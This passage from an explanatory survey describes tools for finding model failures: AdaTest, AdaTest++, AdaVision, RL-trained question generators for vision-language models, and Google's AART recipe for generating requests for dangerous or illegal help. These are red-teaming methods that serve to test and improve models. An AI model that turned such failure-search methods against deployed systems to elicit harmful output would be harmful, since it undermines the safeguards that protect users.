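Some leaderboards also retire older models. According to Android Bench's *Changelog* (2026), the benchmark on Google's site for Android developers added Claude Fable 5 and other new models on 8 July and archived several older ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B. Anyone can download GPT OSS 120B, so lack of availability can't be the only reason for archiving models.

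Entrants still upload models in research competitions, where organisers can require them to hand over their code. EvalAI's documentation still describes a system that runs entrants' Docker packages on its servers. CodaLab, an older competition site, stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, but *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* (Letournel, 2026) directed organisers to CodaLab's actively supported successor, Codabench.

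Other leaderboards have closed without a direct replacement. The research institute Ai2 announced that its leaderboards would take no new submissions after mid-May 2025. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested models anyone could download, has also closed, according to the user burtenshaw on the company's site. When MLCommons took over Dynabench, it planned to let researchers submit models and datasets for evaluation, but it is unclear whether the original Dynaboard rankings still accept new models.

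## AdaTest, where a language model proposes tests and a person selects them

On Dynabench, people write the inputs and the software supplies the live model. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a large language model quickly writes inputs by the hundred, and the tester reads a few of them and keeps the fair ones. People are slow to write good tests but can spot bad ones at a glance, so the tester can easily reject the many generated sentences that don't fit the behaviour they expect. Ribeiro had also led the work on CheckList.

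AdaTest therefore involves two models, the target model and the proposing model, which was OpenAI's GPT-3 in Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments.

### Tests, failure scores, topics and trees

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about how the target model should behave on it. The simplest expectation gives the right answer, for example that "This is so great!!" is positive. An expectation can also just rule out one answer, which suits a sentence like "It's not bad" that could reasonably be positive or neutral but not negative. Another kind requires the same answer for two inputs, such as "good" and "good." with a full stop.

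For models that produce free text, the expectation can describe a property of the output. A Portuguese translation of "The cake's icing" should not contain "cereja", which means cherry. A toxicity classifier should not flag a text generator's completion of "Immigrants are". The tester doesn't have to list every acceptable answer, which avoids the problem Dynatask had with "couch" and "sofa".

The software runs each test on the target model and calculates a failure score, which is high if the model fails and low if it passes. The score can be pass or fail, but a graded score is more useful. For example, if the model should not label a sentence "negative", the score can be the probability it gives to that label. Two sentences that score 0.05 and 0.45 may both pass, but the second is a much better place to start looking for a failure.

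A topic is a named group of related tests that can contain smaller topics, like folders on a computer. The whole structure is called a test tree. In the main example, a topic called Sensitive holds statements about people's identities, and the tester later divides it into Racial, Immigration and others. The tester works on one topic at a time, partly because GPT-3 produces better tests when the subject is narrow. The tree grows during testing, unlike CheckList's grid of capabilities, whose rows are fixed at the start.

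### The Testing Loop

AdaTest finds failures by repeating these steps, which make up the Testing Loop:

1. The tester opens a topic that contains a few tests. The target model may pass all of them.
2. The software selects some of these tests, seven by default, and writes them out as a list. Tests with high failure scores tend to go last, because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what GPT-3 writes next.
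3. GPT-3 continues the list. The software requests one new item at a time, typically 25 to 150 times for each prompt.
4. The software runs every proposal on the target model and calculates its failure score.
5. It sorts the proposals with the highest scores at the top.
6. The tester reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and may file some of them in new subtopics.
7. The accepted tests join the topic, and the loop starts again.

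For a topic about disappointed hopes, the list included "I really wanted to like this, but I did not." and "We were hopeful, but disappointed." GPT-3 added "This movie was not as good as I expected." The prompt contains no instructions, and the software leaves out the expected answer when it is the same for every test. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the simplest format biased the proposals least. They request single tests because long lists tend to converge on one subject.

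The software favours high-scoring tests when it picks the seven for each prompt, but it varies its picks so that the prompts don't become repetitive. It adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random 25% of the time, and penalises any test that closely resembles one already picked. It also avoids tests from existing subtopics, which the tester has already explored. If a topic is empty, the software borrows examples from neighbouring topics and labels each with the name of the topic it came from.

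GPT-3 is not trained during this process and never receives the failure scores, which affect its output only through the choice and order of examples in the prompt. Ribeiro and Lundberg compare the loop to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical method that explores a large space by proposing random moves and accepting or rejecting each one. In AdaTest, GPT-3 proposes tests and a person accepts or rejects them.

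### "I am a racial minority"

The Sensitive topic started with sentences from CheckList that a sentiment model should not label negative, such as "I am a black woman". These sentences had not revealed such errors in commercial services. One round of proposals found that Microsoft's sentiment service, Text Analytics, labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. In its own account of AdaTest, Microsoft describes the harm as a service that might treat comments from particular groups more negatively.

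Another high-scoring proposal was "I am tired of being silenced". The service correctly labelled this one negative, so the tester rejected the test. Accepted tests went into the new subtopics Racial and Immigration. The tests in Immigration were only close to failing, so the tester opened that topic and requested more proposals, which included "I am an undocumented new hire". A few more rounds produced failures such as "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing" in other subtopics.

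Sorting by failure score puts tests whose expected behavior is wrong at the top of the list, along with the real failures. The share of these false failures grows as the target model improves, as it did with the claimed errors in ANLI's later rounds. A tester working on a very good model may therefore have to reject most of the tests at the top, and AdaTest has no other check on them.

### Hill-climbing

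In hill-climbing, a tester uses the worst failures found so far as the starting point for the next search. One participant in Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments accepted these four suggestions in turn while testing the sentiment service:

| Suggested test | Labelled positive? | Service's confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | No | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | No | 0.28 |
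| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Yes | 0.6 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Yes | 0.94 |

All four remarks are negative. The service passes the first two tests, since 0.28 can't be the highest of three label probabilities. A tester who saw only passes and failures would have no reason to prefer the pizza sentence to "This is not good". With the graded score, the pizza sentence goes near the end of the next prompt, and GPT-3 produces more sentences that begin "I didn't think". The service gets the last of the four wrong with high confidence, although the tester started with a sentence it handled easily.

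Some failures depend on details that few people would think to vary. The service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. It labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but changed the label to positive when the reviewer added a remark about being sure to find a better place. Microsoft describes a similar failure in a commercial model, which handled "I have never been happier" correctly but labelled "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town" as negative.

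### Ten experts with AdaTest and CheckList

To measure AdaTest's benefit, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP. The participants tested the sentiment service and GPT-2, an older text generator that suggested the next word of a sentence. Each participant worked on four combinations of model and topic, once with AdaTest and once with CheckList, for eight minutes each time. They started each task with four tests that the model passed and tried to find as many failures on that topic as possible.

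The researchers built a web page for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and displayed the model's scores immediately, so that AdaTest would not benefit from a better interface. They also randomised which tool came first. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. CheckList did better in only one comparison, by a single failure.

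The absolute numbers are fairly small. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. At those rates, an eight-minute session yields about two to four failures with CheckList and five to 16 with AdaTest. The count also depends on how the researchers distinguished new failures from near-duplicates. The escargot and egg sentences, for example, differ in only a few words.

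CheckList was at some disadvantage because its templates take time to write, and eight minutes may be too short for them to be useful. But templates also tend to miss failures that depend on exact wording. CheckList's own tests on these subjects had found error rates of only 4% for plainly positive sentences and 0% for negated positive ones, while the participants found many failures of both kinds. According to Ribeiro and Lundberg, participants also tried a much wider variety of sentences with AdaTest, even allowing for what templates can do.

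The researchers gave participants the topic and the first four tests, so the fivefold gain applies only to searching within a chosen topic. In the earlier CheckList study, coming up with ideas for what to test seemed to be the harder part.

### Twenty-four people without technical training

The second study recruited 24 people in the United States with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity and that publishers use to moderate discussions. Participants looked for acceptable political opinions that Perspective would label toxic. The instructions limited them to statements they would feel comfortable posting themselves, so any failure they found could affect them.

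Each person tested two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, in random order. For the side they disagreed with, they had to role-play someone who held those views. On each topic they spent five minutes writing sentences on a page modelled on Dynabench, then ten minutes with AdaTest. The page updated Perspective's score at every keystroke, which made trial and error faster than on Dynabench itself.

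Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Microsoft describes this slightly more cautiously as "up to a tenfold improvement".

Unlike in the expert study, AdaTest always came second, so participants had five minutes beforehand to learn what Perspective tended to flag. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this practice explains at most a factor of 2.5, because people found failures 2.5 times faster on the Dynabench-like page when they used it for their second topic. Dividing the tenfold gain by 2.5 would leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

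They call 2.5 a loose upper bound, and it is generous in one respect because participants had also used AdaTest for ten minutes by the second topic. But it may miss what people learned about a particular topic. Someone who discovers that Perspective reacts to a certain word in left-wing opinions can use that discovery at once with AdaTest, but it may not help with right-wing opinions. The longer AdaTest session could also have raised its rate. If a person needs three minutes to find a productive approach, a five-minute session leaves two minutes to use it, while a ten-minute session leaves seven. Randomizing the order and giving both methods equal time would have settled both questions.

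The baseline also used the researchers' own page, where one person worked alone for five minutes. It had none of the bonuses, repeated practice or independent validation that Dynabench's projects relied on. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much suggestions help a beginner than of how AdaTest would compare with a full Dynabench round.

### Writing for the other political side

Six more participants then judged whether they could imagine posting the failing tests for their own political side. They approved tests from people on that side twice as often as tests from people who were only pretending to be on it.

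This is the most direct evidence in the early work on live testing that the tester's background affects the quality of the tests. Language skill is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same people wrote for both sides. With ten times the rate and twice the time, AdaTest would have produced roughly twenty failures for every one from the other page, so GPT-3 probably wrote most of the sentences that the six people judged. If so, the testers mainly chose among suggestions, and they still chose less well for a group they didn't belong to.

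With only six judges, the factor of two is a rough estimate. Playing a political opponent is also an unusually hard case, because people may exaggerate views they dislike. Even so, the result supports Ribeiro and Lundberg's argument for recruiting testers from the groups that a model could harm. They add that it often isn't practical to find experts in every such group, so it is more valuable to have a tool that untrained people can use.

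It also affects how to read the tenfold gain, which seems to be based on the testers' own judgments of what counts as a failure. A faster tool gives a tester more opportunities to accept statements that members of the group would reject.

Nobody can now repeat the study exactly. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-3 models to be withdrawn on 4 January 2024. Perspective was still running in 2026, but *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained its model without letting users select an earlier version. When other researchers rescored a large set of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Testers looking for harmless statements that Perspective flags could therefore get quite different results from one version to the next.

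Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have released the model's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but live testing requires running the model on newly written sentences.

### Translation and name recognition

Both studies used models whose errors are easy to see. To try harder tasks, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited one bilingual speaker with no technical background to test two commercial products. The first translated English into Portuguese, which marks gender on many nouns and adjectives. The tester looked for translations with wrong or inconsistent gender, such as one that calls somebody's wife a male doctor. The second product labelled names in a text, and the tester looked for mistakes in its "person" category. The tester had 20 minutes per product, split between a Dynabench-like page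 and AdaTest.

| Product | Failures found without suggestions | Failures found with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 32 |
| Name recognition | 0 | 16 |

Without suggestions, the tester combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, as in "My mom is a doctor". The failures found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates, in sentences such as "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". In name recognition, the suggestions led to sentences in which the tested system mistook an organisation or a product for a person, as in "I think Alikat is a good form of cash money".

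One person's results can't provide a reliable ratio, because another tester might have found more failures unaided. The variety of the failures is more informative than their number. When working alone, the tester kept rearranging the same few ideas, much as the DynaSent crowdworkers did when they wrote from scratch.

AdaTest also found new failures in a production model that had already been through several external red-teaming reviews. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave the tool to the team behind the model, which matched text with videos. One short session revealed a gender bias the team had not known about, and the team then set out to build test trees for all its production models. This is an anecdote from a team that liked the tool, with no count of failures and no comparison with another session of ordinary red teaming.

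### Using a test tree on another model

A finished test tree can be a starting point for testing another model. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the Sensitive tree, which they had built against Microsoft's service, on Google's. They found failures immediately in most topics. In the immigration topic they found none until one round of new proposals produced "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's service labelled negative. They added such failures to the topic and then tested Amazon's service. It passed every test in the enlarged topic, but another round of proposals produced failures such as "I am a DREAMer", a term for people whose parents brought them to the United States as children without legal status.

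Someone who ran only the existing Immigration tests on Google's and Amazon's services would have concluded that neither had a problem. Used that way, a tree is a fixed test set. It is mainly useful for testing a new model because it gives GPT-3 relevant examples to work from when proposing more tests.

A tree built for one task can also help test another. Ribeiro and Lundberg took topics from the sentiment tree, changed the expectations and used the sentences to test Google's and Microsoft's translation services. They translated each sentence from English into another language and back, so that an English speaker could notice when the meaning had changed.

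| English sentence | Portuguese translation | Translation back into English |
|---|---|---|
| I don't recommend this dish. | Eu não recomendo este prato. | I highly recommend this dish. |
| I am a legal immigrant | Eu sou um imigrante legal | I am a cool immigrant |
| This burger is out of the park! | Este hambúrguer está fora de moda! | This burger is out of style! |

In the first two rows, the Portuguese is correct and the error is in the back-translation. "Legal" is also an informal Portuguese word for "cool". In the third row, the Portuguese is already wrong. The back-translation shows that something changed but not at which step, so Ribeiro and Lundberg had native speakers mark the errors.

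A test tree is not a fair way to compare models, however, because AdaTest can display scores for two models while searching for failures in only one. When Ribeiro and Lundberg searched for failures in Microsoft's sentiment service, the suggestions tended to reveal more failures there than in Google's. As with DynaSent's test sets, that difference reflects which model the search targeted and does not show that Google's service was better.

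### Failures that the count leaves out

Both user studies measured failures found per minute. This measure counts "I really like this place" labelled neutral the same as "I am a racial minority" labelled negative, although the second failure is much more serious. It also does not account for how widely the tester has searched.

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that testers can find failures equally fast even when some cover a subject much more broadly than others. They had 20 graduate students test how well ChatGPT judges whether a text supports or opposes a position on feminism or climate change. Participants used a rebuilt version of AdaTest for one subject, and for the other they also had Weaver, a tool that displays a language model's map of ideas related to the subject. If a tester starts from "online toxicity", the map might include "spreading misinformation"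 as one way people cause it. Participants tested for 25 minutes, then spent five minutes listing ideas worth testing later.

Participants found about 11 failures per session with either tool, or 0.44 per minute. But with Weaver they identified 57.6% more ideas, which covered 47.7% more clusters of related ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to earlier clusters and refined what they had. Yang and colleagues see this as a weakness of hill-climbing, which keeps a search close to the problems it has already found.

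The comparison somewhat favours Weaver because its users could select ideas from the screen, while the others had to think of ideas and type them in. Listing more ideas also does not necessarily mean finding more failures. Yang and colleagues expect that the extra ideas would lead testers to more failures in longer sessions, but they did not test this. The study does show that two groups of testers can have the same failure rate and very different coverage.

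Rastogi and colleagues, including Ribeiro, found related problems in AdaTest when they set out to improve it as AdaTest++. GPT-3 proposes tests similar to the existing ones, but testers can't see what counts as similar or describe in words a different kind of test they want. Rastogi and colleagues also expected the proposals to lack variety, because language models don't reflect the real world's full diversity. AdaTest still relied on the tester for its first tests and topics, though it can propose names for new topics. Ribeiro and Lundberg recommend using this feature at the top of a tree, where GPT-3's proposals for individual tests are often unsuitable.

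Testers are not shown a failure if the language model never proposes a test for it. Ribeiro and Lundberg mention that GPT-3 could not produce good text that was very long or in a language missing from its training data. Gaps in subject matter are harder to detect. Yang and colleagues measured some of them by checking whether Weaver's maps, which a later OpenAI model generated, contained the ideas that participants had thought of without Weaver. The maps contained 86.9% of the ideas about feminism and 91.4% of those about climate change. The missing ideas were often very specific or combined two subjects, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries.

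These figures describe maps of ideas, not AdaTest's proposals, and they don't count anything that both the participants and the model overlooked. Weaver also steered people away from some of their own ideas. Participants who used it rarely explored women in science and technology, a topic others had thought of unprompted. An AdaTest tester can address a gap by writing a test by hand, which the software can then use as an example for later proposals. However, only a tester who already suspects the gap will think to do this.

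## AdaVision, the same method for image models

AdaTest users can test a suspected gap by typing a sentence, but testing an image model requires pictures, which they can't type. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco, Lundberg and Ribeiro, 2023) introduced AdaVision, a tool adapted from AdaTest's code that searches for existing pictures on the web.

AdaVision tests image classifiers, which name the main subject of an image; object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object; and captioning models, which describe the image in a sentence. Each test is an image and an expectation about the model's output, and a topic is a group of images that fit a description such as "red stop signs".

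### From a description to a batch of photographs

The search relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The description "stop signs covered in snow" should therefore have an embedding close to those of photographs of snowy stop signs, even if the original captions didn't mention snow.

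The pictures come from LAION-5B. LAION (2023), the non-profit organisation that published it, puts the collection at more than 5.85 billion entries, which are links to content on the public web and not copies of the images. A session goes like this:

1. The tester describes a topic in words.
2. CLIP converts the description into an embedding, and the software retrieves the images in LAION-5B with the nearest embeddings.
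3. The software runs the target model on these images and displays its output next to each one.
4. The tester marks each test as passed, failed or off-topic.
5. The software mixes the embeddings of up to three failed images into a new query and retrieves another batch.
6. A small classifier, trained on the tester's labels, sorts the new batch so that likely failures come first.
7. The tester labels some of these, and the search repeats from step 5.

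AdaVision's search is close to AdaTest's Testing Loop, but it retrieves images instead of generating text. Using failed images in the query is a form of hill-climbing. Images have an advantage over text here because a photograph's embedding can reflect the camera angle, lighting or background clutter, so the search can follow a pattern that the tester hasn't noticed or couldn't easily describe.

The tester has to judge more than in AdaTest, where the software can often score a sentence against an expected label. A detector may draw a box around only half of a sign, or a captioning model may describe everything in a kitchen except a pan on fire, and a person has to decide whether that is good enough. The tester labels an image off-topic when the search has returned the wrong kind of picture. For example, if a search for stop signs in snow returns a give-way sign and the detector correctly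 does not label it a stop sign, the result should not count for or against the detector.

When a topic stops producing anything new, AdaVision uses GPT-3 to suggest others. It inserts the names of the target model's classes into prepared prompts and offers GPT-3's replies as topics, so the tester does not have to think of every unusual setting for a stop sign alone.

### Mixing embeddings

An embedding's direction carries its meaning, so it is convenient to scale every embedding to length 1 and picture it as a point on the surface of a sphere. The ordinary average of two such points lies inside the sphere. AdaVision uses spherical interpolation instead, which moves along the surface from one point to the other. For two embeddings p and q separated by an angle θ, with a share λ given to q, the result is:

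mix = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] × p + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] × q

Suppose the angle is 60° and the two images count equally, so λ is 0.5. Each weight is then sin 30° / sin 60° = 0.5/0.866 ≈ 0.577. Weights of 0.5 would produce a vector of length 0.866, while these weights produce one of length 1.

The choice of formula probably has little effect on which images come up. With equal shares, spherical interpolation and an ordinary average give the same direction, so a search that compares directions would return the same images. If q has a quarter share, spherical interpolation gives a direction 15 degrees from p, while an ordinary weighted average gives one 13.9 degrees away.

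### When a group of failures counts as a bug

Every model makes some mistakes, so one misread photograph is weak evidence of a systematic problem. Gao and colleagues define a bug as a topic whose failure rate far exceeds the baseline rate. If a detector misses 5% of stop signs in general but 30% of those covered in snow, snowy stop signs are a bug. A developer could respond by, for example, collecting more winter photographs. To estimate a topic's failure rate fairly, the tester needs images of the topic that the search did not pick for their difficulty.

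### Forty testers

In the main user study, 40 people looked for bugs in classification, detection and captioning models, using both AdaVision and a non-adaptive version of it. They found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision. Gao and colleagues also counted bugs: 28 people found at least one with AdaVision and 12 of them found two or more, compared with 16 and 1 for the non-adaptive version. Subtracting gives the full distribution:

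| Bugs found | People, with AdaVision | People, with the non-adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| One | 16 | 15 |
| Two or more | 12 | 1 |

Almost the same number of people found exactly one bug with each tool. AdaVision halved the number who found none, though three in ten people using it still found no bugs. It also made finding a second bug fairly common instead of very rare.

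The non-adaptive version of AdaVision already gave people a way to find pictures, so the doubling measures only what the adaptive steps added and isn't directly comparable with the larger gains in AdaTest's user studies. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the failed images in the query and how much from the classifier that sorts the results.

### Comparison with automatic error clustering

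Domino, an earlier method, looks for groups of failures without a tester. It clusters similar errors that a model makes on a labelled dataset and generates a description of each cluster. Gao and colleagues compared the failure rates of AdaVision's topics with those of the groups from two versions of Domino for two image classifiers, the large ViT-H/14 and the older, smaller ResNet-50.

| Classifier | AdaVision | Domino, two versions | AdaVision's rate as a multiple of Domino's |
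|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 28.47% | 8.6% and 7.33% | 3.3 and 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.93% | 20.44% and 25.45% | 2.8 and 2.2 |

Domino's rates are probably low because a description can easily fit a cluster of errors without identifying their cause. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a dozen photographs of bananas, most of which happen to include a bowl. "Bananas in a bowl" accurately describes the cluster, but the classifier may handle nearly all other photographs of bananas in bowls correctly. An AdaVision tester would discover this within a batch or two and move on, because the search keeps supplying new pictures of the same topic.

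The gap was also wider for the better classifier, ViT-H/14, than for ResNet-50, though two classifiers are not enough to establish a trend. A plausible but untested explanation is that ViT-H/14 makes fewer errors, so Domino had fewer examples to find a pattern in, while an AdaVision tester can keep searching beyond the labelled dataset.

Gao and colleagues did some of the labelling for their evaluations themselves. Whether a borderline answer counts as a failure is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers may lean towards the result they expect. It would take a great many borderline cases to produce a threefold difference, but independent labellers would have made the exact figures more trustworthy. Domino also takes much less human time, since nobody has to label images.

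### Training on the failures

As with text models, developers can use the failed tests as training data. Gao and colleagues gave a classifier extra training on 600 images from topics where it had bugs. Its accuracy on new images from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for testing classifiers, did not fall. On five other test sets, its accuracy on the classes covered by the extra training rose from 78.0% to 84.0%.

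The researchers also trained the classifier on generic images to check whether extra pictures of a class help even when they don't expose a bug.

| Accuracy on | Before | After training on generic images | After training on AdaVision's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the buggy topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Treated classes in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

Generic images, which need no tester to find them, produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points of improvement on the buggy topics and 4.1 of the 6.0 points on the other five test sets. The testers' work clearly helped on the problems they had found, cutting the remaining error rate from 17.5% to 8.8%, but it added only 1.9 points on the other test sets.

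The experiment covered a single round of testing and repair, so it does not show whether testers could find new bugs in the repaired classifier just as easily. A developer planning to use AdaVision regularly would need to know this.

### Pictures the search can't find

AdaVision can test a model only on images that are in the collection and that CLIP can match to a description. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in specialist fields. If a radiologist asks for chest X-rays with a particular rare fracture, the public web may have few of them, and CLIP may not be able to tell them apart from ordinary X-rays.

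CLIP's errors can also hide a target model's failures on everyday photographs. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to "a cup to the left of a plate" and "a cup to the right of a plate", the results will mix both arrangements, and the tester will have to mark about half of them off-topic. A target model that makes the same error would be especially hard to test this way.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

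By default, AdaVision also depends on an outside service, LAION's public search site, which it queries through a software package called *clip retrieval*. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and its derivatives on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete it. By 5 January 2024, a user of the search package had reported that the LAION-5B search was down.

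AdaVision's example code gets its topic suggestions from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model due for withdrawal that same week. The tool was therefore set to lose both outside services in its standard setup within about two weeks. The method still works with replacements, but anyone who downloads the code must now supply them.

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. Child-protection organisations and Thiel had supplied digital fingerprints of known illegal material, which LAION used to find and remove 2,236 links without opening them. Many of those links were probably already dead. Researchers must now give their affiliation to get the data. It is unclear whether LAION's public search site ever became available again to tools like AdaVision.

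Testers can instead build their own search index with the *clip retrieval* package, using either Re-LAION-5B or pictures they already have. Using existing pictures could help in specialist fields. For example, a hospital could index its own scans, although CLIP might still be bad at telling them apart. Re-LAION-5B is increasingly out of date because LAION added no new links to the original data, which end in September 2022. Testers therefore can't use it to check how a model handles objects that appeared later. LAION also strongly advises against using the dataset in industrial settings, which makes it a doubtful choice for a company testing its own product.

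The episode also exposed a risk to testers, who see whatever images the search returns. AdaVision's example setup turns on a filter for unsafe images, but LAION had also filtered the original dataset, and illegal links still got through.

### Searching for failures in vision-language models

Many newer image systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Tests for these models need both parts, and several tools from 2026 generate them automatically. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the tester with a second model. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train this model to ask questions that the target model answers wrongly. The second model adapts its questions to the target's replies.

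Jain and colleagues object to manual testing because it is expensive, hard to scale and biased. People tend to ask about the most prominent object in a picture and overlook small details, so they miss some of a model's weaknesses. This criticism also applies to AdaVision, because its users choose the topics, even if GPT-3 suggests some of them. But the tester also decides whether an answer is wrong, and software that takes over this decision can make mistakes.

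*FuzzingRL* (2026) draws on fuzzing, in which software engineers feed a program large numbers of varied inputs and watch for faults. The method divides the abilities of vision-language models into 24 areas and varies the form of the questions in eight ways. Among other failures, it looks for contradictions, where a model changes its answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. As in CheckList's invariance tests, software can detect a contradiction without being given the right answer.

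*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) presents MoST, which alters the image, the question or both until the target model fails to locate an object. Large enough changes would make the object impossible for anyone to find, so the study also compares the models' accuracy with people's on the altered images. Software does all the searching for failures, and people then check that the tests are fair.

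## AdaTest++ and later tools for testing chatbots and agents

AdaTest sorts tests by their failure scores. For a classifier, the score can be the probability of a wrong label, but a chatbot's answer doesn't come with a number like this. If a user asks for the best restaurant in Seattle and the chatbot names one, the software can't check whether the restaurant exists. The tester can ban particular words from the answer, but few mistakes in free text can be caught by looking for a single word. Someone has to read each answer before the software can sort the tests, so reading speed limits the search.

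Another problem, which also affects classifiers, is that even a well-sorted list of failures is still a list of separate sentences. Developers need to know what those sentences have in common, and so do testers when they decide what to try next.

### AdaTest++

Rastogi and colleagues designed AdaTest++ mainly to help testers form a theory of what is wrong. They relied on research into sensemaking, the process by which people turn scattered observations into an explanation. It has four stages when someone studies a model:

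- Surprise: the tester notices that a chatbot has answered a question by repeating it.
- Schema: the tester creates a topic for answers like this and looks for more.
- Hypothesis: the tester guesses which questions cause the problem and writes tests to check.
- Assessment: the tester decides what the findings mean for the model as a whole.

AdaTest++ adds a box where testers can describe in plain English the tests they want the model to propose. It also keeps a diagram of the topics on the screen, with the number of passes and failures in each. Because people often change their minds about what counts as correct while labelling, testers can also mark an answer "Not sure", which moves the test to a separate folder.

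To help beginners write requests, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience of studying the harms of algorithms, test a sentiment classifier while thinking aloud. Some started from known weaknesses, such as negation. They also formed theories from failures. When the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one researcher suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half. The team turned these strategies into five templates, which request:

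- a test in a given style on a given subject, such as a stereotype about religion
- a test that contains a given phrase, with an example to follow
- a test that fits a pattern, such as "The employee gives their best effort but" followed by a mild criticism
- tests similar to ones the tester has selected
- a list of the kinds of test that a subject might need.

The third template resembles CheckList's, but the tester only describes what belongs in the gap, and the proposing model finds the words.

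### Six practitioners test two models

Six employees of a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment analysis service for bias about people's identity, starting with 13 ready-made topics. The other three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3 for false answers, starting with two examples.

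| Average per person | Sentiment service | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests marked as failures | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Tests marked as passes | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures from tests written by hand | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from AdaTest's usual suggestions | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from the first three templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

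Participants found about 0.8 failures per minute, which is within the range of the earlier AdaTest studies, where testers received a specific topic. Nobody used the original AdaTest for comparison, so the study can't show how much the new features helped. Only two of the 27 topics participants created overlapped, which suggests that more testers would have found new failures.

The sentiment service gave a positive label to a sentence about a man from a wealthy family and a negative label to the same sentence with "poor" in place of "wealthy". The bot invented restaurants in Seattle and claimed there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Participants were unsure about far more of the bot's answers than of the sentiment service's. One participant told the bot to suppose that 2 × 8 is 18 and 3 × 8 is 27, and asked for 4 × 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but does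 not follow the pattern in the question.

Early on, participants took ideas mostly from their own lives. One wrote simple maths questions because a child's textbook was lying nearby. Later, they increasingly built on surprising answers to the suggested tests. One participant suspected that the bot would invent evidence when asked, and used the third template to request questions that asked for proof of true and false statements.

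They were worse at looking for evidence against their theories. One participant requested sentences showing bias against Mormons but no neutral sentences about Mormons, so could not tell whether the bias or the mere mention of the group caused the failure. Two others, who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the problems it solved. A tool that produces examples on request makes this mistake easier because it can quickly fill a topic with failures that seem to confirm a theory. The study did not cover the assessment stage.

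### AART: a test set from a recipe

AdaTest++ still needs a person to read every answer. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) moves the human work to the start. Developers decide what their tests should cover, such as which harms, countries and kinds of text. A language model lists possibilities for each category, the developers edit the lists, and the model combines the entries into requests that a safe product should handle properly.

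Radharapu and colleagues at Google demonstrated the method for an imaginary writing tool with users around the world. The harm they chose was helping people commit dangerous or illegal acts. They deliberately left the model's lists unedited, and the list of dangerous and illegal activities included circuses, horse racing and landfills. Such entries illustrate why they call human review critical in real use.

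AART's demonstration produced 3,269 requests. Keywords for the listed activities occurred at a rate of 0.38 per request, compared with 0.03 in the data that Ganguli and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. For places, the rates were 0.41 and 0.02. The comparison heavily favours AART because the keywords came from its own lists, while the crowdworkers were writing for a different purpose. It shows that the model largely followed the recipe and that a company can't assume an existing test set will suit its product, but not that AART's requests are better at making a model fail.

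The researchers also read 120 of the requests and judged 92.5% to be of good quality. But they published no failure rate for any target model, and their method doesn't include a way to judge the answers. For some requests, it's unclear whether the model should comply. A poem about hate crimes in Polynesia could glorify them or mourn the victims, so refusing to write one might be a mistake.

AART doesn't use a target model's answers to choose the next request, so each run produces a fixed test set. Developers can revise the recipe themselves after seeing where a model fails.

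### Growing a test set while revising a prompt

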